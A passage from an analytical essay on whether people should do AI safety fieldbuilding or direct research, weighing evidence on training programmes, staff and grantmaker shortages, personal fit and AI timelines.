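The scoring system also doesn't solve the problem of shared credit. 80,000 Hours gives the example of one group that spends 49 hours helping someone change careers and another that spends one hour, when the change needed both. Each group gets full credit because the change wouldn't have happened without it. If either group's help would have been enough on its own, neither gets any credit. The same researcher might count as a success for a student group, BlueDot, 80,000 Hours and a fellowship, so adding up their claims would exaggerate what fieldbuilding as a whole had achieved.

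Better evidence should be possible. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), evaluation specialist Laura Thomas-Walters examined 17 training programmes and found that none had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part. Thomas-Walters suggested comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out, and checking who worked in AI safety 18 months later. Most programmes are too small to do this alone, so they would probably have to pool their data.

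Even that would not settle whether recruits displace other applicants. To find out, programmes would have to ask employers whom they would have hired instead. Thomas-Walters found that only 80,000 Hours came close to doing so. 80,000 Hours reported 15 cases in which its headhunting led an organisation to hire someone it wasn't otherwise considering.

Ryan Kidd, who helps run the research fellowship MATS, replied that the main goal of MATS is to get talented people into AI safety as fast as possible. It does not aim only at people who would never have been hired without it, though Kidd said many of its alumni were in that position. Another commenter, who works on a training programme, pointed out that a few exceptional participants may account for most of a programme's value, and that a comparison of borderline applicants would miss them. Thomas-Walters answered that exceptional people are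 also the most likely to succeed without the programme. Nobody has the data to resolve this, which matters for the BlueDot example because the estimate treats all 1,000 alumni alike.

### Who is making the case

80,000 Hours and its main funder, Coefficient, both have a stake in fieldbuilding. Coefficient also funds BlueDot, MATS and many university groups, and it ran its survey partly to evaluate its own grants. Asya Bergal, a grantmaker on the team that ran the survey, commented on a draft of the 2026 review. 80,000 Hours endorses Bergal's view that many recent hires at large research and policy organisations could do more good by founding or joining fieldbuilding organisations. The survey and the recommendation therefore aren't independent.

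Coefficient also funds technical and policy work, so as an organisation it doesn't depend on fieldbuilding being the better option. It may also have better evidence than it has published, since Kidd says it has carried out several detailed investigations of MATS that it never made public. But Bergal acknowledges having no rigorous way to compare fieldbuilding with direct work, so the claim that fieldbuilding is better still rests on the judgement of people who specialise in it.

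### Multiplying harm

A successful fieldbuilder also multiplies any harm that recruits do. 80,000 Hours accepts that fieldbuilders might put off capable people, steer others away from better options, or bring in people who do bad work. It thinks these outcomes are comparatively rare because most fieldbuilding prompts people to think about their careers without forcing them into a particular one, people tend to notice when advice doesn't suit them, and one bad impression seldom makes someone give up on AI safety.

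That is a reasonable answer to worries about careless advice. It is less convincing if the harm comes from the work itself, because rare harms can still outweigh common benefits. For example, if BlueDot added 100 careers, of which 90 each did one unit of good and 10 each did ten units of harm, the result would be a net ten units of harm.

Someone who joins an AI company to make its models safer may also help it build more powerful ones. BlueDot lists Anthropic and Google DeepMind among its alumni's employers, and a 2018 example from 80,000 Hours of a 100-point career change was becoming an AI strategy researcher at OpenAI. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that the EA movement has grown too close to such companies. Someone who agrees might give some of those 100-point changes a negative score.

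80,000 Hours mentions the view that the field has done more harm than good so far, for example by speeding up AI development by drawing attention to its economic potential, or by associating AI safety with liberal politics. It says that anyone who thinks most current AI safety work is harmful has a valid reason to avoid fieldbuilding, but could still build up the parts they consider useful.

This advice is sensible, but it is harder to follow than the equivalent advice for researchers, who can refuse to work for AI companies if they distrust them. Fieldbuilders can choose what to teach and whom to admit, but they have little control over where people go afterwards.

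## Staff shortages, personal fit and timing

80,000 Hours' second argument is that fieldbuilding organisations can't find enough qualified staff. This is about the next person to enter the field, so it could hold even if the average researcher does more good than the average fieldbuilder.

Suppose someone is the best applicant for a research job and the only good applicant for a fieldbuilding job. The research job would produce 10 units of good a year with them in it, or 9 with the runner-up. The fieldbuilding job would produce 6 with them in it, and would otherwise stay empty. They would therefore add 1 unit a year by taking the research job and 6 by taking the fieldbuilding job. The difference shrinks if the displaced runner-up would find other useful work in AI safety.

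The choice also depends on how much better the best applicant is than the runner-up. 80,000 Hours notes that some AI safety jobs draw hundreds of applicants, but that the best candidate is often far ahead of the second best. A large number of applicants therefore doesn't mean the best one is easy to replace. If the runner-up for the research job would produce 3 units instead of 9, the best applicant adds 7 by taking the job and should stay in research.

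### How scarce fieldbuilders are

80,000 Hours spoke to leaders of organisations across the field. They broadly agreed that fieldbuilding is among the most impactful work in AI safety, that many people in direct roles should be doing it instead, and that good fieldbuilders are very hard to hire because many qualified people never apply. 80,000 Hours does not say how many leaders it asked or how many disagreed.

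One of its examples is the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Thousands of people applied for a single round of IAPS's three-month policy fellowship. During the same period, IAPS advertised a job helping to run the fellowship, and only a few qualified people applied.

80,000 Hours also cites an estimate that about 2,000 research fellows would finish training in 2026, compared with about 300 fellows of other kinds. Two fieldbuilding organisations, Kairos and Constellation, give the details in their 2026 post *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists*. They expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to go through about 20 research fellowships, some of them in policy research. The other 300 fellows were in seven programmes, mostly for journalists, entrepreneurs, communicators and policy staff. Only one of the seven, Kairos's Pathfinder Fellowship for university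 organisers, was for fieldbuilders, and most of its participants still intended to become researchers. Kairos and Constellation estimated that the existing routes into fieldbuilding led to just 5 to 10 hires a year.

The ratio of research fellows to other fellows is weak evidence of a shortage, because it leaves out the number of jobs. Kairos and Constellation estimate that the current workforce has a few thousand researchers and a few hundred people in other roles, so the fellowships roughly match the existing balance. Their applicant figures are more informative. In their experience, and that of organisations they know, a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies often attract hundreds of applications but only 0 to 5 qualified applicants.

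Demand for fieldbuilders also grew during the year. Kairos had three staff in January, then raised $50 million and advertised ten roles, which by its own earlier estimate was enough to absorb a year's supply (Kairos 2026). Supply can grow quickly too. Kairos and Constellation started the Generator Residency, a three-month programme for generalists, and its first cohort had 27 people, according to *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*. If most of them stay in the field, the shortage of junior generalists could be much smaller within a year or two.

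### The shortage of experienced people

Evidence of a shortage is stronger for experienced staff than for fieldbuilders in general. The 80,000 Hours newsletter *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), which reported the views of Ryan Kidd of MATS, mentioned fieldbuilders, but also research managers, founders, mid-career professionals and executives who had managed teams of 30 or more.

Other evidence comes from asking employers directly. Barnes (2025) reported a survey for 80,000 Hours in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*. MATS carried out 23 interviews in late 2025, and BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* covered research, policy and communications. 80,000 Hours cites two surveys in its review of scaling organisations, one of which may be the one Barnes described.

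| Source | Hardest people to find |
|---|---|
| Barnes | Chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, European citizens who know AI |
| MATS | Senior researchers who can mentor and supervise |
| BlueDot Impact | People who can lead work independently and care deeply about AI risk |
| 80,000 Hours | Chief operating officers, chiefs of staff, directors of operations, senior programme or people managers |

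These employers mostly want people with management experience, so their staff shortages don't mean they urgently need new graduates. Some of the people they find hardest to hire would do direct work rather than fieldbuilding. The shortage of managers still supports 80,000 Hours' advice, because its definition of fieldbuilding includes research managers and people who run fellowships.

80,000 Hours says experienced outsiders struggle to fill the gap because employers want managers who know the field and can reason about strategy in it, for instance when deciding how much risk to take with public relations. That judgement is hard to demonstrate from outside, and the best candidates often have families and demanding jobs, which leave little time for courses and conferences. Many experienced applicants therefore get early and rather vague rejections.

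This does create openings for some junior people. Many organisations promote their own early-career staff into senior positions because they can't find suitable outsiders. One expert told 80,000 Hours they would accept several fewer years of management experience in a candidate who could clearly stand in for the organisation's leaders on strategic questions. Junior people might therefore reach senior jobs quickly, but only once an organisation has hired them.

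### What one more grantmaker adds

80,000 Hours' review of grantmakers, who find and assess projects for donors to fund, quotes a May 2026 hiring post by Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving. He wrote in the post, published by Coefficient Giving, that a new AI grantmaker there would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. He added that with one fewer grantmaker, the money would usually "just sit in an account for another year".

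The amount is plausible. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026), a review of the public evidence on hiring, cites an estimate of 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide. Dividing the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient plans to spend on AI in 2026 among them gives $17 million to $33 million each, and some of them work for other funders.

However, Muehlhauser says that without the new grantmaker, the $30 million would usually still go out, but a year later. If that delay made the grants 20% less useful, the new grantmaker would add the equivalent of $6 million, plus whatever they gained by choosing better projects. The benefit would be much larger if the backlog lasted so long that the money came too late to matter. 80,000 Hours also notes that a junior grantmaker outside Coefficient probably won't move $30 million, though it thinks a few million can still fund dozens of people for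 several years.

A commenter on Muehlhauser's post doubted that staff were the real constraint. They named five well-known organisations that could each use another $10 million, and described another fund that hires people for a month or two to give away millions. The commenter had also heard that Coefficient wanted people with about six years' experience, and worried that appeals like Muehlhauser's led thousands of capable people to apply for jobs they couldn't get.

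Muehlhauser replied that generalist posts often suit people straight out of university, but that Coefficient can hire only so many of them before it needs more experienced managers. Another commenter pointed out that the recent graduates he named had all gone to Harvard or Oxford. Muehlhauser said some of the unfunded organisations might want other donors, not meet Coefficient's funding standard or still be waiting for a review. He also expected the new staff to spend most of their time planning strategy and finding founders for new projects, which takes far more work per dollar than answering applications.

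Even so, Coefficient regularly hires fewer people than it plans to, and it extended the deadline for this round because too few had applied. The need is also likely to grow. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give away $37 billion to $100 billion a year, across all causes, once both companies go public. It thinks AI safety would need dozens more grantmakers even if giving only doubled from its 2026 level. The evidence for this shortage is probably the strongest, but few readers could do this work straight away.

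### The limits of evidence from employers

Employers know which of their vacancies are hard to fill. They are less able to judge whether a researcher should leave a job elsewhere to fill one, because they don't see what work the researcher would give up. Kairos and Constellation say generalists are harder to find than researchers, but decline to make a strong claim about which group has more impact. They published their argument to announce a training programme for generalists, so they had a reason to stress the shortage.

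Zurek found that much of the public evidence came from a few sources, particularly Kidd, MATS and Coefficient's grantmakers. There was almost no recent public information about hiring in policy organisations, and no solid evidence that the field had too few founders. Zurek had been in AI safety for only four months and had entered it through a fieldbuilding fellowship, but still treated several of the claimed shortages as unproven.

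Some vacancies may stay open because employers look in the wrong places. Zurek wrote that there were almost no pools of experienced fieldbuilders outside AI safety and effective altruism. When a commenter questioned this, Zurek replied that such people exist but are hard to find. Another commenter disagreed, saying that environmental, labour and religious movements have decades of experience in building a field, and tens of thousands of organisers. Zurek also argued in the review that fieldbuilders need deep knowledge of AI safety that they can't get from reading groups. But several employers in Barnes's survey thought a BlueDot course or a fellowship could be enough for a talented person, or for someone with one to three years of relevant experience, except in technical research.

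A 2025 critique of the field's training programmes, published on an EA forum, blames the way people enter AI safety. Research fellowships accept fewer than 5% of applicants, and completing one is among the clearest ways to show commitment to the field. Employers then fill management and advocacy jobs with people chosen for their research ability. Someone who might have been excellent at government work, but is too weak a researcher to get a fellowship, concludes that the field has no place for them.

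If this critique is right, it may be better to train people who never wanted to do research than to persuade researchers to switch. However, some commenters with hiring experience preferred technical people for management. One said they could teach a researcher to manage adequately but couldn't teach a manager enough technical knowledge to set good priorities. At least for research management, this supports 80,000 Hours' advice to people suited to direct work.

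Direct work has shortages too. MATS found a shortage of senior researchers, and Benjamin Todd has said that METR, which measures what AI systems can do, told him it had about 30 "amazing" projects but enough staff for only one or two in the next quarter. In 2017, 80,000 Hours cited a shortage of researchers as a reason to recommend research. Its 2026 evidence shows that fieldbuilding jobs are hard to fill, but not that they are more valuable than other hard-to-fill jobs.

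### Costs and personal fit

80,000 Hours lists three main drawbacks of fieldbuilding, which probably help explain the shortage. The first is weaker career capital outside AI safety. Helping to organise an AI policy fellowship will impress fewer employers than advising a senator on technology. Fieldbuilders also tend to learn a little about many topics, have less visible work to show, and may get less training from senior colleagues.

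The second drawback is that fieldbuilding has no standard entry route, whereas future researchers can take machine-learning classes and apply for research fellowships. The third is that the median fieldbuilding job pays less than the median technical job, although many organisations pay about as much as similar private-sector jobs. However, fieldbuilders can build a network quickly and may be promoted fast if their project grows.

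80,000 Hours adds that people generally find it easier to move from direct work into fieldbuilding than the other way round, so starting in research keeps more options open for anyone who is unsure. One commenter in an online discussion of fieldbuilding proposed an insurance scheme for promising people who try fieldbuilding and fail. It would pay them $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years until they found another decent job. The commenter thought the scheme would rarely pay out for long, because people of that ability overestimate how hard it is to go back.

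The advice depends on the person. Suppose Maya, a strong machine-learning researcher, has an offer from a safety team. She should first ask how much better she is than the person the team would otherwise hire. Kairos and Constellation think the field is gaining less from each additional researcher, especially outside the top 10% of research talent. If Maya is clearly in the top 10%, she should probably take the offer. 80,000 Hours says exceptional direct work may even be someone's best way to build the field, as long as they spend time teaching or mentoring.

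If Maya is good but the team has other applicants nearly as good, research management looks more attractive. She already has the technical knowledge that many managers from outside lack. She could mentor on a part-time programme to find out whether she enjoys helping with other people's research. If she dislikes it, the shortage of managers is a poor reason to switch, because she may contribute less as a reluctant manager than she would as a researcher who is happy in her work.

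Tom is a generalist who ran a large student group and has organised several conferences. He doesn't want to do research, so he would give up little by choosing fieldbuilding, and 80,000 Hours' advice fits him well. His problem is getting hired, because hundreds of people may apply for the same job and he isn't yet experienced enough to be a chief operating officer. He could apply to the Generator Residency or start a small project alongside his current work, then look for a job running events or fellowships. If he had ten years of experience managing a growing company, he would be much closer to what employers say they lack, but he would still have to learn about AI safety.

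### Whether new recruits will arrive in time

Recruiting takes time to produce results, so it is less valuable if the most important period for AI is close. One commenter in the same online discussion guessed that perhaps half of the people who start studying or working on AI safety in the next year will always be worse at AI research than the best AI systems. The commenter expected AI to outperform top human experts by about 2028, and would already put less effort into reaching complete beginners.

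One reply was that people in AI safety have most of their impact by helping others understand the situation, or by building tools that help governments and companies coordinate, rather than through their research. The same person thought talented newcomers would use AI to learn faster and wouldn't need five years of experience. The first commenter agreed that the objection is much weaker for policy and communications, but thought people without some minimum knowledge of AI safety would soon have nothing to add even as managers of AI agents. Another reply was that many people, including some university students, do useful work less than a year after getting involved, so the objection mainly applies to programmes for school pupils.

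MATS's interviews support part of the objection, since they suggest that AI is raising the standard newcomers must meet. Kairos and Constellation think AI may automate safety research sooner than most other work, which would make generalists relatively more valuable. Both points count against training more junior researchers, as most existing fellowships do, but they count less against recruiting managers, grantmakers or policy staff.

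A simple calculation shows how much the deadline matters. Suppose that a researcher and a fieldbuilder each need three months to start work. The fieldbuilder then spends six months running a programme, and the recruits need another year before they are useful. If everyone is equally productive and work after the deadline is worthless, the fieldbuilder needs this many extra recruits to match the researcher:

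| Years until the deadline | Useful years from the researcher | Useful years from each recruit | Recruits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 7 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 1.25 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 4.75 | 3.25 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 9.75 | 8.25 | 1.2 |

Recruits count as extra only if they would not have joined the field anyway. A fieldbuilder who ran several programmes could do better than this, and one who recruited experienced professionals would not have to wait a year for results. Fieldbuilding doesn't need an extraordinary multiplier to do more good than direct work if there are three years left, but with two years left it probably does, unless the recruits are nearly ready to start.

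Todd discussed such deadlines in *We're updating our career advice for the strangest time in history*, a May 2026 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. He described three scenarios: AI might automate AI research within a couple of years and lead to artificial general intelligence by about 2028 to 2030, that automation might come in the early 2030s, or progress might stall for decades.

Todd thinks most people should plan for a somewhat longer scenario than the shortest. He said some people plan only for the shortest, because the world would be least prepared for it and each person's work would therefore matter more. But a student might not even have graduated by then, and someone who had spent ten years working their way up in government might be 10 or even 100 times more able to help than a new graduate. Established professionals have less to gain from waiting and can focus on the shortest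 scenario.

He described the best year to aim for as the point where a person's rising ability to help crosses the falling value of help. Strictly, if impact is ability multiplied by the value of help, it peaks when ability grows at the same percentage rate as the value falls. If the value falls 20% a year, someone whose ability grows 50% a year should keep preparing, but someone whose ability grows 5% a year should act now.

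Todd also said shorter timelines had strengthened the case for working directly on AI instead of building effective altruism, which he called "one step more indirect". The same reasoning counts somewhat against AI safety fieldbuilding, which is also indirect. But Todd was comparing AI work with building a community that could switch between causes, and he did not argue against recruiting for AI safety. He listed management, hiring and communications among the field's biggest needs.

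He thinks people can move into AI safety within months, and suggests taking a short course, talking to people in the field, applying for many jobs and doing a small project to show employers. He also warns that many of the jobs are very competitive, and says those who get no offers could spend a year or two learning a useful skill in a start-up, in government or on another cause before trying again. That is reasonable advice for Tom if he expects powerful AI to take until the 2030s to arrive, but if the shortest timeline is right, his second attempt might come too late.
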